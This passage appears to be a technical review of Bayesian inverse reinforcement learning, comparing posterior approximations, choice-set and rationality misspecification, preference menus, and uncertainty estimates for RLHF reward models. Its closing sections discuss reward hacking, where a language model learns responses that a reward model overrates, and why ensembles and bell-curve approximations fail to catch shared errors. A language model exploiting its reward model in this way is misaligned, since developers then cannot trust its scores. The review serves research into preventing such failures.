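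QVIRL makes a further approximation. The ELBO averages the log-probability of each demonstrated action over q, but QVIRL averages the probability first and then takes the log, using a formula that Bajgar and colleagues found reasonably accurate. This makes it easier for q to keep a hypothesis that explains the action badly, as long as other hypotheses in q explain it well.

The difference is easy to calculate for the ten-route example. The table gives the probability of "averse" that maximises each objective.

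| The person's routes | ELBO (exact here) | Log of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One safe | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Five safe | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| One hazardous | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The effect is small when the person avoids the hazard and large when they drive across it. After seeing the person cross, an expected-value planner with the exact posterior detours only if crossing saves less than 0.14. With the other objective, it detours whenever crossing saves less than 0.90, so it is over-cautious about a hazard the person has shown to be acceptable. The size of the error may be quite different for QVIRL, which fits Gaussians over many Q-values rather than a single probability.

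QVIRL doesn't need AVRIL's λ, because its rewards follow from its Q-values, and on small maps it has no such weight to tune. In continuous environments, however, it can evaluate the KL term only on batches of states. Bajgar and colleagues have to give that term a weight, so the width of the posterior again depends on a tuned number.

### One hundred gridworlds

The comparison on 100 random gridworlds used ValueWalk's samples as the reference posterior. Each of the 64 squares had a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. The agent saw five demonstrations of up to five steps from a simulated expert with β = 2. Bajgar and colleagues tuned AVRIL's λ on ten separate maps to match the reference as closely as possible, help a designer would not normally have.

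| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.486 ± 0.011 | 1.704 ± 0.007 |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.432 ± 0.013 | −2.437 ± 0.009 | −7.568 ± 0.284 |
| True reward inside 90% interval | 88.8% ± 0.4 | 90.1% ± 0.4 | 52.1% ± 0.6 |
| Expert's action probability inside 90% interval | 91.0% ± 0.3 | 91.3% ± 0.3 | 72.7% ± 0.5 |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted actions | 0 | 0.207 ± 0.003 | 0.250 ± 0.004 |

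The figures after ± are standard errors across the 100 maps. AVRIL is overconfident. If its posteriors had been centred correctly, 52% coverage would mean that their standard deviations were less than half the right size. The centres were also biased towards the prior.

AVRIL does much better in the last row, where its predicted actions are only a little further from the reference than QVIRL's. A method can predict a person's actions fairly well even if its uncertainty about the reasons for them is poorly calibrated. Matching doctors' decisions is therefore weak evidence that a reward posterior is accurate.

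QVIRL's coverage is almost perfect, but this test is less demanding than it seems because the true rewards came from the same normal distribution that the agents used as their prior. An agent that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also have had 90% coverage. Its log density would have been about −2.52, assuming the score is an average per square, and even ValueWalk improved on that by less than 0.1. Distance from ValueWalk's posterior is a better measure, and QVIRL's distance is less than a third of AVRIL's.

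Bajgar and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty estimates were useful for choosing which demonstrations to request. The agent could pick the starting square for each new demonstration, up to 30 times. It learned nearly as well with QVIRL as with ValueWalk, but with AVRIL it stalled after about ten demonstrations. This fits the formula for AVRIL's variance, in which further demonstrations do not reduce the spread.

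On larger problems there is no near-exact posterior to compare with, so the evidence is about performance:

- **Spacecraft landing and motorway driving.** QVIRL reached expert level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL and two other imitation methods, and its results varied less between runs. With enough demonstrations, all of them did well.
- **Atari games.** Learning from screen images, QVIRL scored 19.7 ± 0.6 on Pong, where IQ-Learn, a method that learns only a single estimate, scored 20.0 ± 0.2. On Space Invaders the scores were 701 ± 42 and 740 ± 31.

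The Atari results show that QVIRL can scale without losing much performance, but they are not evidence that a posterior improves the average score.

In a separate gridworld experiment, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the wrong β. Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality did less harm than overestimating it, and even helped when there were very few demonstrations. With a lower β, the agent treats each choice as weaker evidence, so it is less likely to read too much into a small sample.

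### What caution cost

In a small example of how QVIRL's posterior is meant to work, an agent in the corner of a map can reach the goal through a square whose reward it doesn't know, or go around it. Going through has an expected value of 8.0 and going around 5.2, so a planner that uses the average reward goes through. If the planner subtracts two standard deviations from the uncertain reward, the value of going through drops to 2.7 and the agent goes around. QVIRL's posterior for the unknown square was close to ValueWalk's, so the extra caution looks justified.

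On the 100 gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues compared expected-value planners with CVaR planners set to the worst 10% of cases. They scored every policy under both ValueWalk's posterior and the true reward. Returns are scaled so that 0 is a random policy's return and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward, so returns under the posterior can exceed 100.

| Posterior and planner | Expected return | Worst-10% return | Return under true reward |
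|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 | 75.4 ± 1.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 | 75.8 ± 1.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 | 70.8 ± 2.1 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 | 66.9 ± 1.9 |
| AVRIL, mean | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 | −22.2 ± 4.8 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 | 36.7 ± 1.1 |

The comparison between ValueWalk and QVIRL is the most direct evidence on caution in this literature, because the planning rule stays the same while the posterior changes. With ValueWalk's posterior, switching to CVaR planning lowered expected return by 4.4 points and raised the worst-10% return by 2.2. With QVIRL's posterior, the same switch lowered expected return by 16.8 points and raised the worst-10% return by 0.7.

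The two gains are smaller than the standard errors, so neither is reliable by itself. QVIRL's loss of 16.8 is more than three times its combined standard error, even if we treat the two policies' errors as independent. The policies ran on the same maps, so the true uncertainty about the differences is probably smaller, but Bajgar and colleagues don't report it.

ValueWalk was bound to do well on this measure because its planner used the same posterior that scored it, so the gap between the two methods is more informative. With the same CVaR rule, the QVIRL planner scored 18.1 points lower than ValueWalk in expected return and 12.4 points lower in the worst 10%. If QVIRL had only made the planner too cautious, its expected return should have been lower but not its return in the worst cases. Both were lower, so the planner was probably avoiding some squares that were fine and entering others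 it should have avoided. Counting the squares each policy entered would have shown this directly.

CVaR planning raised AVRIL's mean return from 5.4 to 27.1 in Bajgar and colleagues' table, although they write that it lowered the mean return for all methods. AVRIL's return under the true reward also rose, from well below that of a random policy to well above it. Its average rewards were so misleading that planning with them did harm, and a planner that relied on them less did better. Agents on these maps can stay in one place, so a single square with an inflated average may have been enough to trap the agent that planned with the averages. The improvement shows that even an overconfident posterior can contain some useful information about where it is unreliable. With CVaR planning, AVRIL was still 48 points behind ValueWalk in the worst 10%.

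The policy that is optimal under the true reward scored only 64.0 ± 3.4 in expected return and −4.1 ± 4.5 in the worst 10%. Five short demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 squares, and this policy does not avoid a square just because no demonstration visited it, so it is reckless given what the agent knows.

### Calibrated on average, cautious in the wrong places

QVIRL's intervals contained the true reward as often as they should, but its caution gave up reward without effectively reducing risk. Both can be true because coverage is averaged over squares, so the intervals can still be misleading for the particular squares a planner has to choose between.

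For an extreme case in the ten-route example, suppose half of all people are averse to the hazard, and an agent gives "averse" a probability of 0.50 whatever it observes. The agent is perfectly calibrated, since half of the people to whom it assigns this probability are averse. But it detours for everyone when crossing saves 1.8, including people who have just driven across the hazard, and it crosses for everyone when crossing saves 2.4, including people who have avoided the hazard five times.

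Even a posterior that learns from each person can make an agent cautious in the wrong places if its tails have the wrong shape. Suppose the exact posteriors for the rewards of two squares are exponential distributions facing opposite ways, both with mean −3 and standard deviation 3. One has a long tail towards very bad rewards, and the other has an equally long tail towards good ones. A Gaussian with the right mean and variance is the same for both squares. Its 90% interval contains the reward 93% of the time in each case, so a coverage test would not reveal the problem.

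| | Exact worst-10% average | Gaussian worst-10% average |
|---|---|---|
| Long tail of bad rewards | −9.9 | −8.3 |
| Long tail of good rewards | −5.8 | −8.3 |

A CVaR planner with the exact posteriors would give up as much as 4.1 units of reward to enter the second square instead of the first. With the Gaussian fits, it is indifferent between them, so it is under-cautious about the first square and over-cautious about the second. Bajgar and colleagues found long tails of bad rewards in several of the nine squares on their small map, where QVIRL's Gaussians roughly matched the means and variances. They suspect that the tails of QVIRL's posterior are less accurate than its mean, which would explain why QVIRL compared much better with ValueWalk when the planner used the mean than when it used CVaR.

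Coverage of individual squares also can't reveal errors in how rewards vary together. A route's return is the sum of the rewards on its squares, so its worst cases are much worse if those rewards are likely to all be low at once. QVIRL models these correlations and AVRIL doesn't, but the coverage figures would be the same even if QVIRL got every correlation wrong.

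## The case for comparing a person's choice with fewer alternatives

The methods so far compute, approximate or cancel Z(w) for a choice set that the designer has supplied. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) argue that this set will inevitably be wrong, especially for robots that assist people with disabilities, because people differ so much in what they can demonstrate. Designers usually include every motion the robot could make, which is more than most people can produce. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend erring on the side of too few alternatives, by comparing a demonstration only with a few similar or simpler ones. Z(w) is then also easy to compute, because it is a sum over a short list.

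### A spilled cup of coffee

In the main example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm is so hard to control that the person can keep at most 25% of the coffee in the cup. The robot considers two rewards, one for coffee kept and one for coffee poured out. If it assumes that the person could have kept any amount, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee, for any positive β.

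To illustrate the role of Z(w), suppose the possible motions keep 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee, both rewards run from 0 to 1, the prior odds are even and β is 5. With all five motions in the choice set, Z is the same under both rewards and cancels. The demonstration scores 0.25 under the reward for keeping coffee and 0.75 under the reward for pouring it, so the probability of "upright" is only 0.08.

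This person, however, could only have kept 0 or 25% of the coffee. Z summed over those two motions is 4.5 for "upright" and 191 for "spill", because both motions spill most of the coffee. The probability of "upright" rises to 0.78, although the demonstration and the two rewards have not changed.

### Risk as misplaced confidence

Jonnavittula and Losey measure a robot's confidence by the Shannon entropy of its belief, which is zero when one reward has all the probability and highest when every reward is equally likely. They define risk as the difference between this entropy and that of an ideal learner who knows the person's true choice set. The robot is risk-seeking if its belief has lower entropy than the ideal learner's, and risk-averse if its belief has higher entropy.

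This standard differs from the exact posterior used so far, which takes the designer's choice set as given. The standard measures both model error and confidence, and confidence is not the same as caution. In the ten-route example, an agent that gives "averse" a probability of 0.50 has the highest possible entropy, yet at s = 2.4 it crosses the hazard, while an agent that gives "averse" 0.66 detours. Jonnavittula and Losey would call the first agent the more risk-averse one.

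Their proofs assume that the person always picks the best available trajectory, that the robot's set includes this trajectory, and that no two trajectories have the same reward. Under a given reward, a demonstration then has likelihood one if it is the best trajectory in the robot's set, and zero otherwise. Adding alternatives can only rule out rewards, because one of them may beat the demonstration, so a robot with too large a set keeps the same rewards as the ideal learner or fewer. Removing alternatives can only restore rewards, so a robot with too small a set keeps the same rewards or more.

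Inferring lower entropy from fewer rewards also requires a roughly uniform prior. If one reward starts with 90% of the probability and two others share the rest, ruling out the most likely one makes the robot less sure.

In the worst case, a set of alternatives that is too large can lead the robot to put all its probability on a wrong reward, because the set may include a trajectory that the person could not produce but that scores higher than the demonstration under the true reward. If the set is too small, the demonstration may be its only member, which makes it the best choice under every reward, so the robot learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey consider learning nothing the safer failure, which is reasonable if the prior is itself cautious.

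Waiting for the person to reveal their choice set doesn't work well, because people demonstrate what they want and not everything they can do. If someone can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, there is at least a 51% chance that they never flip it in 100 demonstrations.

### Generating the alternatives

Jonnavittula and Losey's robot generates alternatives from each demonstration. It makes some by adding small random deformations to the demonstrated path, and others by searching for a similar path that needs fewer joystick inputs or on which the inputs change less. The robot sums over these alternatives and the demonstrations to get Z(w).

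The experiments used simulated people with various limitations, such as a driver who sees only nearby lava and a player who controls three race cars but can steer only one at a time. Across four environments and a range of β values, robots that assumed the person could do anything were more confident than the ideal learner, while robots that used small sets of alternatives were less confident. Robots that used the full method recovered what the person wanted from flawed demonstrations.

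In the user study, ten students steered a seven-jointed robot arm with a two-axis joystick and gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. The tasks were to reach around an obstacle with a gripper they couldn't rotate, stack a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion, and carry coffee with controls that tilted the cup as it moved. The full method had lower error in the reward weights and lower regret than either a robot that assumed unlimited ability or one that used only random deformations. Participants also rated it significantly higher (p < 0.01).

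All three tasks prevented people from showing what they wanted, so the usual large set of alternatives was bound to be wrong. A fair test of the recommendation to use fewer alternatives would also include skilled users. If someone can hold a cup level but tilts it on purpose, comparing the tilt with clumsier alternatives may make it look like their best attempt to keep the cup upright.

### When fewer alternatives make an agent surer

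A smaller set of alternatives can make the agent less doubtful when people make mistakes or have equally good options. Suppose the person on the ten-route map knows all ten routes and takes a safe one, but the agent compares it only with the five hazardous routes. Z falls from 10 to 6 for "indifferent" and from 5.09 to 1.09 for "averse". The probability of "averse" rises from 0.66 to 0.85, and the entropy drops from 0.92 bits to 0.62. By Jonnavittula and Losey's measure, the smaller set has made the agent risk-seeking, but the agent is also more timid, since it now detours at s = 3.

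Removing alternatives still raises the likelihood of the demonstration under every reward, as in the proof. But the likelihoods are no longer just zero or one, so they can rise by different amounts, depending on which alternatives the agent leaves out. Here the likelihood rises from 0.10 to 0.17 for "indifferent" and from 0.20 to 0.92 for "averse". If the agent had instead dropped the five hazardous routes, both likelihoods would have been 0.20 and the probability would have been 0.50.

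The set of alternatives that gives 0.85 is plausible. Clumsier versions of a careful drive will often run into the hazard, and in the coffee task the robot inferred what people meant because the generated alternatives spilled more than the people had. The method succeeded there by drawing a stronger conclusion from the demonstration, which is not the benefit the proofs establish.

Economists have a test for when a reduced set of alternatives is safe to use. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, stated that any subset of the true choice set would give consistent estimates, which approach the right values as the data grow. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation"*, replied that this is generally false. A result Daniel McFadden published in 1978 requires multiplying each option's term by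 the probability that the researcher would have built the same reduced set if the person had chosen that option. This correction cancels only when the probability is equal for every option in the set, such as when the researcher keeps the chosen option and draws a fixed number of others at random. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, accepted the point and now require the set's definition to be symmetric among its members.

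A rule that keeps the shown route and every hazardous one fails this test. If the person had taken a hazardous route, the rule would have produced a different set, one without the safe route. With McFadden's correction, the hazardous routes drop out of the sum and the probability of "averse" is 0.50, so the agent's extra confidence came entirely from how it built the set. Jonnavittula and Losey's sets probably fail too, because simplifying one of the simpler paths would not recover the original demonstration.

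### The opposite advice

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied the same problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* and leaned towards large choice sets. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

Freedman and colleagues sort errors by how the robot's set of alternatives relates to the person's, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option in either set. They simulated 24 cases of each kind in gridworlds with lava. The person always gave the best demonstration in their set, and the robot used the Boltzmann formula. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true set, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

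| Robot's set | Best option open to the person? | Typical belief | Mean regret (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | Overconfident | 0.04 (0.49) |
| Too large | Yes | Underconfident | −0.04 (0.49) |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | Overconfident | −0.001 (0.60) |
| Too large | No | Underconfident | 0.23 (0.64) |
| Partly overlapping | No | Varied | 2.06 (6.38) |

The effect on confidence is the reverse of what Jonnavittula and Losey proved because, as in the ten-route example, removing options under the Boltzmann formula raises some likelihoods much more than others. The regrets fit their view better. The coffee example belongs in the fourth row, where the person can't produce the best option but the robot assumes they can, and a large set of alternatives lowered reward on average in that row.

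The worst failures are in the last row. If the demonstration is the worst item in the robot's set, the robot updates towards the opposite of the truth. In one case, the regret reached 24.7. Freedman and colleagues suggest a large set partly because it makes this kind of error less likely. A designer who aims for a small set could easily end up in the last row by leaving out some things the person can do and including others they can't.

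The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the two sets turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero when each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped, the person would give the same demonstration with either set, and the robot plans for expected value. This result averages over designers who guess too large a set and designers who guess too small a set, so it doesn't help a designer who always errs in the same direction.

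The results also don't support a strong preference for large sets. With 24 cases, a mean regret of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the first two rows show no reliable difference. The median regret was zero in every row. However, one realistic bias caused high regret. When the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, they had to demonstrate a long path through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67 even though its belief was underconfident.

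Good evidence shows that people often consider only some of the available options. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) analysed car insurance deductibles and found that only a limited choice set could explain the choices of more than three in four households. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) warns that ignoring which options a person came across confuses exposure with taste. These findings show that the set of alternatives usually compared with a person's choice is too large, but they don't show which options a designer should remove.

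### Getting the person's rationality wrong

Choosing the rationality coefficient β is similar, and the usual advice is again to assume the person is less rational. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found in gridworld simulations that overestimating β led to much more regret than underestimating it. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, but without mistakes the true reward is among the best explanations at any β.

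Suppose a careless driver, whose real β is 0.25, crosses the hazard once. The correct probability of "averse" is 0.35, but an agent that assumes a β of 1 computes 0.03. It will then cross the hazard to save as little as 0.14, when it should cross only to save at least 1.40. Now suppose the driver's real β is 1 and they take a safe route, but the agent assumes a β of 0.25. The agent computes 0.59 instead of 0.66 and crosses at s = 2.4, where it should detour. Assuming a low β keeps the agent close to its prior, as a short inner chain does.

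Ghosal and colleagues also state that a robot grows more confident, by Jonnavittula and Losey's entropy measure, as β increases. They prove this only for the extremes, and the claim isn't true in general. In the earlier variant with a slightly shorter safe route, raising β to 50 brought the probability of "averse" back down to 0.51.

More recent work also suggests that moderate errors in β are tolerable. Bajgar and colleagues' finding that a slight underestimate does less harm came from tests with four values of β, 30 random seeds and up to 15 demonstrations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that their guarantees for using a learned reward in new environments still hold when β is wrong, with an added error proportional to how far the person falls short of optimal behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity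 of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β. That result applies to an agent that knows the person's policy completely and whose decisions stay the same if every reward is doubled. With only a few demonstrations, β still matters because it determines how far the agent moves from its prior.

### Getting the person wrong

The same 2024 analysis proves that a wide class of models, including the Boltzmann model, tolerates no error in either of two other assumptions about the person: the discount factor, which sets how much they value later rewards, and their beliefs about how actions lead to new states. Some changes to a reward leave behaviour the same at one discount factor but not at another, and these changes can be arbitrarily large. *On the Sensitivity* reaches the milder conclusion that reward error grows at most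 linearly with model error, partly because it assumes that the data identify a single reward. A Bayesian agent falls between these two cases because its prior makes very large changes improbable.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* also contains a more pessimistic theorem, which applies when actions are continuous. For any finite set of demonstrations, there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the agent assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This person differs from the model precisely at the demonstrated actions, which is unlikely in practice. The researchers did not find this problem when they fitted a policy to ten people playing a lunar-landing game, many of whom misjudged gravity and crashed. The reward error shrank as the assumed model got closer to this policy.

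Systematic biases are a more realistic threat. *Human irrationality* concludes that treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than relying on the prior alone. Adjusting β helps with some biases. When Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from feedback on known rewards, regret fell for simulated people who were short-sighted or fixated on extreme rewards, but not for those who were too optimistic about their luck. Estimating β also helped in a study of seven people whose controls made demonstrations difficult. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β between judgements, giving less weight to those that probably reflect a bias.

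No single value of β can correct every case. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people who sometimes choose between two answers without thinking enough about them. Even if the majority is right about every pair, fitting the standard Boltzmann model to their choices can reverse the ranking of two items.

### Exact inference over the wrong set

This evidence supports the claim that model error can outweigh approximation error, but not that it usually does. None of these studies varied both errors together, and in the ten-route example the two are similar in size. After one safe demonstration, ignoring Z(w) gave values from 0.50 to 0.98 depending on the coding, while leaving out the wrong routes gave 0.50 or 0.85.

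Suppose the person who had heard of only the five safe routes takes one of them on each of five occasions. The right probability of "averse" is still 0.50, but an agent that assumes all ten routes were considered and computes Z(w) exactly gets 0.97. The exchange algorithm gives the same answer because it simulates choices from the set the designer supplied. Its simulated indifferent person takes a hazardous route half the time, so the agent treats the real person's five safe choices as evidence of aversion. Running the sampler longer doesn't correct the error, because it gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong posterior.

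A poor sampler can do better here. With two inner steps, Double Metropolis-Hastings gave 0.73 after five safe demonstrations, which is closer to 0.50. A short inner chain rarely gets far from the demonstration, so it behaves somewhat like a small choice set. But if the person knew all ten routes, 0.73 is much too low, and there is no way to tell from the sampler's output which case applies.

An agent can instead treat the choice set as another unknown. If it assumes the person is equally likely to know all ten routes or only the safe ones, the probability of "averse" is 0.57 after one safe demonstration and 0.65 after five. The probability never exceeds two thirds, however many safe routes the person takes, because someone who knew only the safe routes would also have taken them. To become surer, the agent would have to find out which routes the person knew.

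## Avoiding the problem with comparisons and small menus

An agent that doesn't know which options a person had in mind can show them a set of options to choose from. Suppose it offers the person one safe route and one hazardous route on the training map, and they take the safe one. The choice set is now those two routes, so Z is 2 for "indifferent" and 1.02 for "averse", and the probability of "averse" is 0.66. This probability is the same as with all ten routes, but the normaliser has only two terms and the agent knows which routes belong in it.

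Designers who take this view would rather collect data whose normaliser has few terms than approximate one with many. Because the agent fixes the menu before the person answers, it also avoids the bias that arises when it builds alternatives around their choice. However, somebody has to answer the questions, and each answer covers only the options on the menu, so a menu of two safe routes would have taught the agent nothing about the hazard.

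### A menu of reward functions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) applies this idea to designers who write rewards. The agent repeatedly offers the designer a small menu of proxy rewards, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The likelihood is the same as in inverse reward design, except that Z sums only over the menu. As in Sample-Z, the agent solves the planning problem for a pool of proxies beforehand, but it then needs no further planning to update its beliefs.

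In one example, Alice wants a cheap flight but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She writes a reward that penalises price and stops. With this reward, the agent picks the right flight in training, a $7 nonstop, so she never notices that she forgot about overnight flights. Inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight was the best one. A menu can instead offer two proxy rewards, one that would lead the agent to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but the agent learns from Alice's choice how much she dislikes flying overnight.

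The agent chooses the menu it expects to learn the most from. It calculates how uncertain it is about the answer, then subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true reward. The subtraction rules out menus such as two equally safe routes, where the answer is unpredictable but uninformative.

Longer menus can provide more evidence per answer. If someone picks the only safe route from a menu of ten, the probability of "averse" rises to 0.90. Mindermann and colleagues also found that large menus did better on the first question, but that small ones did better after a few questions, because by then the agent mostly needed to compare second-best behaviours.

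Mindermann and colleagues tested small menus with simulated designers on two tasks, choosing among 100 flights and moving around a grid with 20 objects. After as few as five questions, small menus led to less regret in new environments than full inverse reward design. The researchers limited this comparison to 10,000 candidate rewards so that they could calculate the full normaliser, Z(w), exactly. Full inverse reward design therefore did worse because it had less information, not because it approximated Z(w) badly.

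We can learn little about caution from these results, since the agent planned with the average reward. The simulated designers also followed the assumed choice model exactly, with the right β, but real people may find it hard to compare two mediocre behaviours.

An agent can still be confidently wrong. In one experiment, the true reward depended on products of features but the agent considered only weighted sums, and its posterior had low entropy while its regret was high. The normaliser had few terms and the agent computed the posterior exactly over its list of candidates, so the error came entirely from the agent's model of the reward. An agent that allowed for products did well, even though its menus contained only weighted sums.

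Menus still can't reveal the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, so Liampas repeats the questions in batches of new environments. Having the person answer each question separately for every environment in a batch gave more accurate results than having them give a single answer for the whole batch.

### Two options at a time

The shortest useful menu has two items. If a person compares trajectories A and B, the Boltzmann formula becomes

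P(A preferred to B | w) = exp(β w·φ(A)) / [exp(β w·φ(A)) + exp(β w·φ(B))]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. As with the full normaliser, the zero point of a feature doesn't matter.

Comparisons also remove the planning problem from inference, because the agent only has to score two trajectories it already has. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) used this to make sampling practical for video games. Its method, Bayesian reward extrapolation, trains a neural network on ranked demonstrations and then freezes every layer except the last. The frozen layers compute the features φ, which the last layer combines using the weights w. The agent calculates each demonstration's features once and can then test a new w with a few multiplications, so an ordinary laptop can draw tens of thousands of samples in minutes.

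The follow-up, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), drew 200,000 samples and tested the method on five Atari games. On three of them, the method beat T-REX, which learns a single best estimate from the same kind of data.

The agent gains this speed by giving up detail. A comparison provides at most one bit of information, and a preference between two whole games doesn't show which moments mattered. The bigger limitation is that all 200,000 rewards share one set of features. If the network gives lava and dirt the same features, every sample gives them the same reward, so a worst-case planner has no reason to avoid the lava. The sampler may describe uncertainty in the last layer well, but it leaves out uncertainty about the features.

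### The other constant remains

Language model developers use the same likelihood on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a neural network called a reward model learns from comparisons to score responses, and developers then train the language model to score well. In best-of-n sampling, the language model instead writes n responses and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Both methods can favour responses that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

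A posterior over rewards could help by lowering the scores of responses whose rewards are uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for example, subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each response's score before choosing the best one. Z(w) is easy to compute because it has only two terms. But the posterior's own normalizing constant, P(D), is now an integral over billions of network weights, and sampling from a posterior that large is impractical.

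Developers therefore use substitutes. An ensemble is a set of reward models trained from different random starting points, whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. The Laplace approximation centers a bell curve on the posterior's peak and sets its width from the curvature there. A Bayesian last layer applies the same idea to only the final layer, which has about 512 weights in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025).

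A small example shows how the bell curve can go wrong. Suppose β is 1, the weight on a hazard can be any number, and the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. The person sees five pairs of routes, one safe and one hazardous in each, and always takes the safe one.

| Posterior for the hazard's weight | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% of the probability lies below |
|---|---|---|---|
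| Exact | −4.3 | 2.3 | −8.6 |
| Laplace | −3.2 | 2.0 | −6.5 |
| Laplace, simplified curvature | −3.2 | 0.44 | −3.9 |

The five answers make positive weights unlikely, but they barely distinguish −5 from −8, because a person with either weight would almost always take the safe route. The exact posterior therefore has a long tail towards severe aversion, which the Laplace approximation misses because it is a symmetrical curve centred on the peak. If crossing saves 4 units, an expected-value planner using the exact posterior takes the detour, while one using the Laplace approximation is under-cautious and crosses.

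The last row uses a simplification from *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models. The correct curvature gives less weight to comparisons whose outcome the model already predicts confidently. Recalculating these weights after every new answer takes a lot of computation, so some methods give every comparison full weight, which treats each one as at least four times as informative as it is.

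Developers can compensate for the agent's overconfidence about familiar features by multiplying all the uncertainties by a constant, but this would make it far too doubtful about unfamiliar ones. For example, the constant that widens 0.44 to the correct 2.3 would also widen the standard deviation of a feature that no comparison involved from 4 to about 21.

Two reward models in an ensemble can make the same prediction for every comparison while one scores everything 10 points higher, which makes their disagreement look large everywhere. *RewardUQ* deals with this by pulling each model's scores towards zero during training.

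### When every member makes the same mistake

Ensembles of reward models were the main remedy for over-optimisation in 2023 and 2024. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of them. Coste and colleagues tried averaging the members' scores, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two rules, which are more pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions but warned that members can share failure modes. They also warned that taking the lowest score can work worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

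Disagreement between ensemble members doesn't measure the error they share. Suppose each member's error has a part common to all members, with standard deviation 2, and an individual part, with standard deviation 1. The members' scores will differ by about 1, but the average of five members will typically be wrong by about 2. Adding members would reduce only the individual part's contribution to the average's error. For example, if all the members learned from the same comparisons that long answers are better, they can all give a long, bad answer nearly the same high score.

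Small ensembles also measure disagreement imprecisely. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. By the same formula, an error of 10% would require 201 members. A variance penalty from a small ensemble will therefore be much too large for some responses and much too small for others, even if the members' errors are independent.

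### Whether the uncertainty tracks real error

Large reward models have no exact posterior, so researchers compare uncertainty estimates with human preferences or with a stronger reward model. This test is useful, but it mixes approximation error with model error.

*RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to vary its predictions. Each reward model learned from one of three sets of comparisons and was tested on a different set. No method was always best. For some methods, including the Bayesian last layer, starting from a network already trained to judge responses mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

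In the detailed calibration test, predicted preference probabilities were within 10 percentage points of the observed rates on average, and the error in the upper and lower bounds was below 1 point. The low error for the bounds is limited evidence of good calibration, because the measure penalises bounds only for being too narrow, so a range from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. The test therefore guards somewhat against overconfidence but not against excessive doubt. It also did not include responses from a language model trained to exploit the reward model, the case where developers most need the uncertainty to be right.

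*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models on preferences generated by a third, "gold" model, which stood in for human judgement. On ordinary responses, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. On responses generated to provoke high disagreement, the correlation was −0.70. The researchers concluded that disagreement is useful for finding bad responses when it is high, but that penalising it throughout training may mostly add noise.

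This suggests reserving the penalty for extreme cases. But the models disagreed on the adversarial responses, so the strong correlation doesn't show that disagreement would identify responses that both models overrate.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble as one baseline in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. On three sets of unfamiliar comparisons, the ensemble was 0.7 to 3.4 points more accurate than a single reward model in ten of 12 tests, and 1.2 and 2.5 points less accurate in the other two. Their own method did better. It describes each response by a small number of non-negative factors and fits a variational posterior over those factors and their weights. With 40,000 training comparisons and the lower-scoring of two base models, it beat a single reward model by 6 to 13 points on the same three sets.

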